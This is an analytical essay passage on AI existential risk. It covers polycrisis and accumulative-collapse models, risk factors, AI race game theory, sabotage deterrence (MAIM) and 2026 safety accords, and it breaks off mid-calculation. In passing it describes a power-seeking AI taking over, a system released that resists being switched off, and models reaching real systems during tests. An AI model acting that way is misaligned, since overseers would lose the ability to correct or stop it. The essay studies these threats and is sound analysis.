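A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales applies the idea to AI in three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve study, and compares this to how NASA engineers examine the ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will.

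Bales assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI agent with unlimited ambitions. Even so, Bales thinks some harms could reduce society's ability to deal with any problem. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Frequent attacks could use up money and staff, as Covid did at its peaks, when British hospitals had little spare capacity. Repeated disasters can also leave communities exhausted and defeatist. Rich people with private hospitals and gated neighborhoods would have less reason to fix public services, and disinformation would make it harder for people to agree on what was wrong.

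Bales describes three main ways this could become an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme power and keep it, AI systems could gradually end up making the decisions that shape society, or a power-seeking AI could take over because a divided society failed to stop it. Each ends with people or machines in charge who can keep things as they are, rather than with civilization in lasting ruin, so Bales explains better than Kasirzadeh's scenario why the catastrophe would be permanent. Accumulated damage to infrastructure would therefore be a step toward something like Case 4, not a permanent version of Case 2.

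Both papers identify possibilities that a simple model of AI risk can miss. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh to argue that a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne needs to include more ways a catastrophe could happen.

### From fragile to irreversible

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites Covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. That helps explain how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Covid is an awkward example here, because most economies were growing again within a year or two.

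Societies also repair damage between shocks. A toy model with invented numbers shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of capacity and each shock destroys 10. Before the next shock, people increase what remains by a fixed percentage, up to the original 100.

- If they rebuild by 12 percent, they recover fully every time, and the shocks never add up.
- If they rebuild by 10 percent, capacity returns only to 99 after the first shock. Half of it is gone after 19 shocks, and all of it after 26, because a weaker society repairs less.
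- If they rebuild by 12 percent but one shock destroys 20 points, capacity returns only to 89.6. Ordinary shocks, which did no lasting damage before, now wear it down to nothing within about 30 more rounds.

The last version is close to Kasirzadeh's scenario, since one moderately larger shock turns a stable society into a declining one. But if the shocks stopped when only 10 points were left, the same society would recover to 100 after about 20 rounds of rebuilding. Many of the shocks probably would stop, because deepfakes, automated trading, mass surveillance and attacks through household devices all need electricity and networks, which would largely fail in a collapse.

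For this reason, evidence that a society is fragile does little to show whether its collapse would last. Kasirzadeh explains in detail how damage accumulates but does not say which of the endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki describe it would lead to, or why.

A defender of the accumulative hypothesis could answer that some systems do not return to normal when the pressure eases. If farm runoff turns a clear lake murky, the lake can stay murky even after the runoff falls back to its earlier level. Similarly, people who had stopped trusting banks, courts and their neighbors might still distrust them after the disinformation ended. This is a good reason to expect a slow recovery but a weaker reason to expect none, because a lake may still clear if the runoff falls far enough, and survivors would have thousands of years to rebuild trust.

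Small shocks can also make a society stronger. In the radiocarbon study, ancient populations that had been through more downturns tended to recover faster. A utility that survives a minor cyberattack learns which weaknesses to fix. Bales accepts that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, and that AI could make governments more capable, but sets these effects aside to focus on how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to examine a threat, but it doesn't establish how likely the outcome is.

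People can learn the right lesson and still be unable to act on it. Cubans knew why their grid kept collapsing, but they still lacked the new power plants and fuel to fix it. Bales worries that a polycrisis would put many countries in that position, without the money or the political agreement to make obvious repairs.

Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That seems fair for a global catastrophe. For a permanent one, the accumulative hypothesis needs more explanation, because a superintelligence that had taken over could itself prevent recovery, while scattered, unrelated AI failures could not.

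### Measuring a risk factor

A blackout could be an existential risk factor even if everyone recovered from it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Ord's term to present-day AI, and also uses it for anything that reduces people's ability to respond to an existential catastrophe.

In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained how to measure such a factor by estimating how much total existential risk would fall without that factor over the next century. He guessed that removing war between great powers would eliminate about a tenth of the total. Since he put the total at one in six, such war contributes about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points, far more than the risk from asteroids. Because this method measures risk factors in the same unit as risks, analysts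 can compare the two directly.

The contributions do not have to add up to the total. If a catastrophe required both a blackout and a war, preventing either would prevent it, so the method would count its full probability under both.

Stories about two disasters striking together also tend to sound more likely than they are. If two independent disasters each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000. Ord concluded that a combination matters only if the first disaster makes the second much more likely or raises a risk that is already large. For instance, ordinary climate change might strain governments enough to increase the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. Ord offered this as a sketch and invited others to put together more alarming combinations.

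### What a recoverable blackout could set off

A government that loses electricity and communications may not know for hours whether the cause is a fault or an attack. It might blame a rival, or fear that it is losing the ability to strike back and decide to strike first. This danger may be greater now than when Ord wrote *The Precipice*, as he has since described a heightened chance of nuclear war starting.

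A blackout could also make dictatorship more likely. Governments often need emergency powers to restore order, but they may not give them up afterward. Bales suggests that disorder could weaken a state and then lead to a coup that produces a much stronger, authoritarian one. If the new rulers had AI surveillance and automated forces, they might be very hard to remove.

Laboratories need electricity for the ventilation and freezers that keep dangerous germs contained. Health officials need communications to spot outbreaks, so a blackout could let a new disease spread further before they noticed it, even if the blackout had not caused the outbreak.

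AI development might also become more careless. Officials desperate to restore power could hand the grid to AI systems that nobody had properly tested, and developers might drop precautions if they saw the blackout as part of a race with another country. But people who had lived through a blackout caused by AI might demand stricter controls.

The table gives invented numbers for these four routes. It assumes a 20 percent chance this century of a very large blackout from which people recover, and it treats the four catastrophes as mutually exclusive so that their probabilities can be added.

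| Existential catastrophe from | Risk without the blackout | Risk if the blackout happens | Blackout's contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 1% | 2% | 0.20 |
| Lasting dictatorship | 1% | 1.5% | 0.10 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 2.2% | 0.04 |
| Uncontrolled AI | 6% | 7.2% | 0.24 |
| Total | 10% | 12.9% | 0.58 |

Each contribution is the increase in risk multiplied by 20 percent. By Ord's measure, the total risk is 10.58 percent as things stand and would be 10 percent if someone pressed the button. The blackout doubles the risk from war and raises the risk from AI by only a fifth, but AI contributes more because it was the larger risk to begin with. If one such blackout in 1,000 also led directly to a permanent collapse, that would add 0.02 percentage points, while the indirect effects add nearly 30 times as much.

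If the blackout instead made developers more careful and cut the risk from AI to 4 percent, the total risk would be 9.7 percent, slightly lower than without a blackout. The blackout would then be what Ord calls a security factor, the opposite of a risk factor, regardless of how many people it killed.

Under the expected-value definition, a risk factor differs from an existential catastrophe only in degree. If the future is worth 100 without an existential catastrophe and 0 with one, the blackout in the table lowers expected value from 90 to 87.1, a loss of about 3 percent. If the blackout had raised the total risk to 60 percent, expected value would have fallen to 40, a loss of 56 percent. That exceeds the 50 percent threshold, so the blackout would have counted as an existential catastrophe even if the power came back within a month.

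Real estimates would be much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. *A Critique of The Precipice*, an essay by four members of the effective altruism movement, praises the idea of risk factors but objects that Ord's probabilities rest largely on intuition and expert opinion. The essay says there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. Measuring a risk factor is harder still because it requires subtracting one such estimate from another, and one of them is for a hypothetical world. A difference of half a percentage point could easily be smaller than the error in the estimates.

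Ord also worries that people could use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, since almost any social problem affects existential risk a little. Calling blackouts a risk factor is therefore not very informative without an estimate of how much they increase the risk.

### Telling accumulation from a run of disasters

If damage accumulates, later shocks should do more harm than earlier ones of the same size, and people should take longer to recover from them. If the disasters are separate, harm and recovery times should show no such trend, or should fall as people learn. Kasirzadeh leaves open which early-warning signals would show that a society was nearing a threshold, and proposes using computer simulations to find out. Repair times would be a practical first measure to examine, because utilities already record them.

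To show that damage accumulates, researchers would have to find that earlier blackouts had worn out equipment, drained repair budgets or driven engineers to leave. A series of similar failures isn't enough, because they may all have the same cause. Cuba's old plants and fuel shortage, for example, could have produced every one of its blackouts even if no blackout had made the next more likely. If Bales's claim about interaction is right, a blackout and a second problem together do more harm than the two would separately. Researchers could test this by comparing blackouts of similar size in places with different levels of unemployment, disinformation or trust in government.

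The evidence so far doesn't show a general trend toward fragility. Estimated death rates per hour without power were no higher in Spain in 2025 than in New York in 2003, although the comparison is weak because the places are so different. Ukraine kept critical services running through repeated bombardment of its grid, but it had a lot of foreign help.

Evidence that the damage is permanent would have to come from after the attacks and shortages had ended. A country whose power supply, institutions and public trust stayed broken long afterwards would be the best available example of the trap that the accumulative hypothesis requires. It would still be an imperfect guide to a worldwide collapse, because other countries could help it rebuild and its people could leave.

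## How racing changes the risk

Countries recover from a blackout faster when their utilities have experienced staff to spare and other countries send help. Racing, meaning competition in which developers or states give up caution to be first, could deprive them of both. It could also make a blackout more likely.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

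The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety. One point makes little difference if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it easily decides the race if they range from 0 to 0.1.

The model represents hostility between teams as enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At enmity 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

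The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Suppose both teams began at complete safety. One of them could cut its safety by 0.01 and raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so it would gain about 0.01. The cut would also add a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have reason to cut. When both have fallen to 0.5, winning is worth only 0.5 on average,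 so the gain from another cut is also 0.005 and neither team has reason to go further. Both would have been better off at complete safety, where each could expect 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The same two teams are more dangerous when they know their own capabilities. If each knows only its own, it sets its safety level at half its capability. The more capable team wins with an average capability of two-thirds, so its average safety level is one-third and the risk is 67 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead in capability. A team at 0.7 facing a team at 0.4 chooses 0.3, because at any higher level the rival could overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions. The average lead is one-third, so the risk is again 67 percent.

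The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and extra teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. At µ = 6 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks then and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

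### Limits and later models

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies the race. The teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterward, all are equally hostile, and they know capabilities either exactly or not at all. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, a reader objected that developers need some safety for their products to work in the real world. This is true of faults that show up in daily use, since no utility would keep buying control software that failed every week, but it applies less to a fault that appears only in a rare emergency, after hundreds of utilities have installed the software.

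Later models changed the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and teams that ignore safety move faster and save money. The baseline version puts the risk only on the team that cuts corners, which fits infrastructure poorly because customers would be the ones to lose electricity. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies might reduce precautions until even the winner barely benefited. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model to study a promise by AI companies to share enormous profits. This could reduce enmity, since a company that shares in a rival's success has less to lose by coming second.

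*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research makes restraint easier but never rules out a race.

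A firm in this model holds back only because a disaster would put it out of business. A week-long regional blackout would mostly harm other people, and the developer might well survive. So firms in the model would have less reason to be careful about Case 1 than about extinction, unless courts made them pay for the harm.

The models also give different results about information. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a cheating firm can get further ahead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, where firms can't respond to each other, the risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown. Real developers release many models over several years and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide, although two firms that knew they were nearly tied might still be tempted to cut corners.

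Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race among three developers. They go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, it would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the accumulated hazard by at least

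N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, *r* is how much they discount the future each month, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. With Gan's values, this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. The common rule requires only 0.25 percent. Each developer bears just a third of the danger that its speed adds, and a month's lead also takes part of the prize from its rivals.

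Gan's 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also fits the model so that racing developers spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead, the common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent. In both versions, developers who act separately go much faster than they would if they chose a speed together.

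### Models released before their safeguards are ready

Safety researchers need time with each generation of AI before the next one arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race shortens that time, so less safety research is finished before AI reaches any given level of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing diverts money from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

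Racing could produce a model that helps attackers plan a blackout before its developer has learned to stop it from doing so, as GAO's tests of consumer products suggest.

Grey and Segerie write that developers often cut planned safety tests short after a rival announces a breakthrough, though they give no measured cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models reached real systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Racing may have contributed, since a developer in less of a hurry might have checked its test environments more carefully, but carelessness would explain the errors just as well.

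The developers' own statements are better evidence that they feel pressure. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect established companies from competition, so these executives may have mixed motives. But their position fits the models, in which each developer would prefer that all of them slow down but is reluctant to slow down alone.

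Outsiders have trouble checking whether a model came out too early. The US government reviews advanced models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of June 2026. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations objected to a confidential process and asked President Trump to publish the framework.

### Shared systems and lost fallbacks

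Utilities seldom race the way AI developers do, since most have no local competitor. The pressure on them to adopt AI comes from costs, companies selling AI, and governments that want growth. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers who could otherwise step in during an emergency.

A utility can save money by letting go of the crews who can run the grid by hand, yet leave the region as a whole worse off. Suppose the crews cost $10 million a year and reduce the expected damage from blackouts by $30 million a year. If only $6 million of that damage would fall on the utility, it saves $4 million a year by letting them go, while the region loses $20 million. The numbers are invented, but the problem is the same as in Gan's model, where each developer bears only part of the danger it creates.

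If many utilities also buy the same AI system, they risk a common-mode failure, in which one flaw affects all of them at once. In the July 2026 water attacks, hackers exploited a device that exposed many utilities at once, but it was not an AI system. There is also little direct evidence that utilities have already given up manual controls because of AI. This mechanism is still mostly a forecast, though regulators could test it by requiring utilities to practice operating without their software.

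Racing also affects grids through AI's electricity use. In September 2026, Trump signed a safety agreement with AI companies and, on the same day, backed rapid construction of data centers despite local concerns (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). If new power plants and lines don't keep up, operators will have less spare capacity when something breaks.

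### Sabotage as deterrence

States might attack infrastructure to stop a rival from winning the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to building a vastly more powerful AI has reason to fear for its survival, whether or not the rival can control that AI, so it will try to disable the project rather than wait. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

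According to Fudenberg and Koh's summary, the threat could include sabotaging or destroying data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think a US crash program to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, so they present deterrence as a way to avoid something worse.

This kind of deterrence seems less stable to me than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and often in secret, so two governments could disagree about whether a project had become threatening. Each would also need to prepare its sabotage in advance by finding weaknesses in the other's networks and keeping them open, and those preparations look much the same whether the target is a data center or a city.

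A large data center often draws on the same grid as homes and hospitals, so an attack on its power supply could black out the surrounding region. Malicious software can also spread well past its intended target, as NotPetya did in 2017. And if a data center failed for an ordinary reason during a crisis, its owners might assume sabotage and retaliate.

Governments and groups they support already gain access to foreign power systems. The Iran-backed attack on a British power plant in 2026 had no known connection to competition over AI. It shows that states are able and willing to attack power systems, but not that they would do so over AI. The case for MAIM still rests mostly on strategic reasoning.

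### Both terms of the product

The 2013 model ends when disaster occurs and does not include recovery, so it covers only how racing raises P(catastrophe). Racing can also raise P(no recovery, given the catastrophe), the other factor in existential risk. A utility without manual crews takes longer to restart its grid. Rival states may refuse to send transformers or engineers, or may keep attacking during the repairs. A developer in a hurry is more likely to release a system that resists being switched off, as in Case 3.

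Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | P(catastrophe) | P(no recovery, given the catastrophe) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without racing | 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Racing raises only the first term | 3% | 3% | 0.09% |
| Racing raises both terms | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |

The chance of catastrophe triples and the chance of not recovering rises by two-thirds, so the existential risk, which is the product of the two, rises fivefold. An analyst who studied only how racing causes blackouts would find the threefold increase and miss the effect on recovery. Racing would be an existential risk factor that contributes 0.12 percentage points.

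The calculation still leaves out futures like Case 4, in which people lose control without any blackout. Competition could matter most in those futures, because a company or country that kept people in charge of slow decisions might fall behind those that did not.

### The case for competing

Competition also speeds up the development of defenses. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026). Some of that innovation gives utilities better tools for finding flaws in their software. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone installs the fix, and utilities install fixes slowly. A faster race helps utilities only if the new tools also shorten that delay.

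Suppose, as in the illustration, that racing still tripled the chance of catastrophe. Better defenses and repair tools would then have to cut the chance of not recovering from 3 percent to below 1 percent for the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe to fall.

Mutual vulnerability may also prevent attacks. GovAI thinks fear of retaliation already deters the states most able to black out the US grid, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough shared danger makes even selfish firms hold back. This is a good argument about deliberate attacks by states, but it does not cover mistakes or an AI system that nobody intended to release.

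The hardest objection to restraint is that a careful developer may hand the lead to a careless one. The 2013 model provides a test, using the same two teams at µ = 1 and enmity 1, with neither knowing any capabilities. If one team commits to complete safety and its rival knows this, the rival has less need to cut safety and does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The rival then wins two races in three, but the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to 12 percent.

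Suppose the rival's safety level stays at 0.2 whatever anyone else does. If the careful team moves from 0.5 to complete safety, the chance of disaster rises from 73 percent to 78 percent, because the careful team now wins only one race in 50. One side's restraint therefore helps if the other is careless because of the race, but can increase the risk if the other would be careless anyway.

Gan finds that if one of three developers slows to the pace that a rule for all three would set, the others cut the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve. This is a large benefit for the world, but the developer that slows down gives up much of its chance of winning the race.

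### Agreements to limit the race

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight that the companies promised for their most advanced models. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies also said they should ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

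These measures could catch errors like those in the 2026 tests. But they are voluntary, and Trump called them morally binding. The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan therefore concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before.

In Gan's model, extra safety work reduces the risk much less without a speed limit, because developers use part of the added safety to go faster. If every developer used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 54 percent. With the same share used for safety under a common speed limit, the chance would be 4 percent. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions and don't measure how well the audits would work.

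On November 9, the French president's office published an international declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies and said the Call remained open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

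The signatories agreed to develop common methods for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The governments also recognized the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, which could give developers a financial reason for caution, which they lack in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

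But the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth. Developers have to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The shutdown promise covers only models within a company's control, so it does little about models that people run on their own computers, although the signatories acknowledge the danger of users removing safeguards.

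Both agreements focus on AI companies. Neither requires utilities to keep manual controls or avoid depending on a single supplier, and neither commits governments to leave one another's grids and data centers alone. The agreements could make early releases less dangerous, but they do little about the other two ways racing threatens infrastructure.

Companies that agreed on a common speed limit might break competition law, and each could gain by secretly going faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats how rival countries could verify each other's restraint as an open research question. Inspectors would need to see the models that companies use internally as well as those they sell. The Accord's auditors might get that access, but the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust the companies' own account.

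## What depends on the label

Slowing AI development, storing spare transformers and paying crews who can run a grid by hand all cost money. How much governments should spend on these measures depends on how bad the disasters they would prevent are. Some philosophers think a permanent catastrophe is so much worse than a recoverable one that priorities should depend largely on whether the damage would be permanent. Others think deaths among people alive today are reason enough to act. Lawmakers and AI companies mostly set their thresholds far below extinction.

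### From Parfit's comparison to maxipok

The usual starting point is Parfit's view that a nuclear war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 percent of people. With 8 billion people alive, killing the last 1 percent would add only 80 million deaths to the 7.9 billion, but it would also end a history that could last at least another billion years. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Parfit compares this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

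Bostrom turns this thought into a rule called maxipok, which tells people to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The reasoning has roughly five premises:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of lives. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to 10¹⁶ lives, even if nobody ever settled space.
2. A life is worth the same whenever someone lives it, and the value of lives adds up.
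3. An existential catastrophe would destroy almost all of this value, while a recoverable disaster would leave almost all of it intact.
4. People can change the probability of an existential catastrophe, at least slightly.
5. People acting for the good of humanity as a whole should choose whatever has the highest expected value.

If all five are true, very small changes in existential risk matter a lot. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. On the same figures, preventing a recoverable Case 2 that would otherwise certainly kill 4 billion people would be worth only as much as reducing existential risk by 0.00004 percentage points.

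But Case 2 can still matter under maxipok. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the survivors never rebuild, the expected loss is 10 trillion lives, or 2,500 times the 4 billion deaths. The rule depends on the probability of a permanent loss, including any loss that a recoverable blackout causes indirectly, so whether anyone calls Case 2 existential doesn't affect the calculation.

Bostrom describes maxipok as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too. Most of the objections concern the premises.

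### Futures that are neither ruined nor excellent

Premise 3 is strongest if almost every future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many futures probably lie in between, so people could do a lot of good or harm without changing the chance of an existential catastrophe. In its main example, small terrorist groups could use engineered diseases to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this risk from 1 percent to zero, but it would make the future 5 percent less valuable by reducing diversity and giving authorities more control over citizens.

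If the future is otherwise worth 100, the world government has two effects:

- Through the chance of survival: (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- Through the quality of the future, if humanity survives: 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5

Someone following maxipok would choose the world government because they would count only the first effect, even though the effects total −4. A permanent world authority over electricity grids, set up to prevent Case 3, could raise the same problem.

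Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilizations might all approach the best possible future over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* doubts this, partly because a permanent dictator might learn what was good and not care. If the paper is right, recoverable disasters matter more than maxipok implies. A Case 2 that left a rebuilt world worth 90 instead of 100 would be as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction, even if recovery were guaranteed.

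### Thorstad's arithmetic

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but questions how many there will be. To last a billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. For even a one in 100 million chance of doing so, which is Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, the risk of extinction would have to average below about two in a million per century. Many people who give priority to existential risk put the risk at 15 to 20 percent for this century alone. It would therefore have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low, including in distant centuries that people today can hardly influence.

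Other dangers also limit the benefit of any one safeguard, because humanity could survive a pandemic this century and die out in a war in the next. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth of its level. In their most favorable model, this costs between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life gained. If the total existential risk is 20 percent per century and the spending helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for good global health charities.

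In simplified notation, the number of life-years gained is:

v × f / r

Here v is the number of life-years per century, f is the reduction in this century's extinction risk, and r is the total extinction risk per century. The same formula shows how much worse extinction would be than a recoverable Case 2. Suppose Case 2 killed 4 billion people who would have lived another 40 years on average, a loss of 160 billion life-years. The table leaves out births that the disaster prevented.

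| Assumed future | Life-years lost through extinction | Compared with a recoverable Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people for a billion years, with no further risk | 10¹⁸ | 6 million times as bad |
| 10 billion people, 1% risk per century | 10¹⁴ | About 600 times as bad |
| 10 billion people, 20% risk per century | 5 × 10¹² | About 30 times as bad |
| 10 billion people, 20% risk this century and 1 in 100,000 per century afterward | 10¹⁷ | About 600,000 times as bad |

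At a constant 20 percent risk, extinction is still much worse, but a moderately likely Case 2 could deserve more attention than a very unlikely extinction. The main reply to Thorstad, shown in the last row, is that risk may be high now and then fall permanently to a very low level. Thorstad's paper mostly sets this possibility aside. Such a fall would restore most of the original argument, but anyone relying on it has to explain what would lower the risk and keep it low. The dispute is mainly about what the future will be like, so "mistakes" is perhaps too strong a word.

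Thorstad's remaining objection is that the population may shrink. Geruso and Spears project that if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Wars and famines could then reduce the number of future lives by perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. The famine in Case 2 would be an extreme example. But such projections are fragile over many centuries.

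### Whose values count

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the usual definitions of existential risk build one contested view of the good into the study of disasters. They call this view the techno-utopian approach and say it combines three beliefs. Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximize total well-being. Transhumanism values using technology to move beyond present human nature. Strong longtermism gives priority to effects on the far future, at least in some decisions.

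Under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think many people would reject that comparison. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view can be true, but think it is risky to let a small, powerful group use one to decide for everyone.

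They also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. A government that called every large grid failure existential might find it easier to justify emergency powers.

Bostrom offers other moral grounds for preventing existential catastrophe. One, from the philosopher Robert Adams, is that humanity's future is a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Another is that people may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons support concern about extinction but don't show that almost all value lies in the far future. This seems right, and it is compatible with a moderate position in which a permanent loss is much worse than a recoverable one, but not millions of times worse.

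People who hold person-affecting views reject premise 2 more directly. They think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that never existing makes nobody worse off. In Parfit's comparison, they would therefore count the first 99 percent of deaths as the greater loss, because it is 99 times as many deaths as the last 1 percent. They would judge Case 2 mainly by how many people it killed and how well the rest lived, whether or not the survivors eventually rebuilt.

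A simple person-affecting view can't explain why it would be wrong to create people whose lives were certain to be miserable, since they would not otherwise have existed. Bostrom adds that future technology might allow potentially unlimited lifespans, in which case the very long run would matter even on a person-affecting view. That reply depends on speculative technology and would apply only to people who lived to benefit from it.

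### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments could spend heavily on preventing catastrophes without settling whether infrastructure disruption counts as an existential risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Relying largely on Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85 percent over a decade.

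They then consider a set of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these reduce the chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

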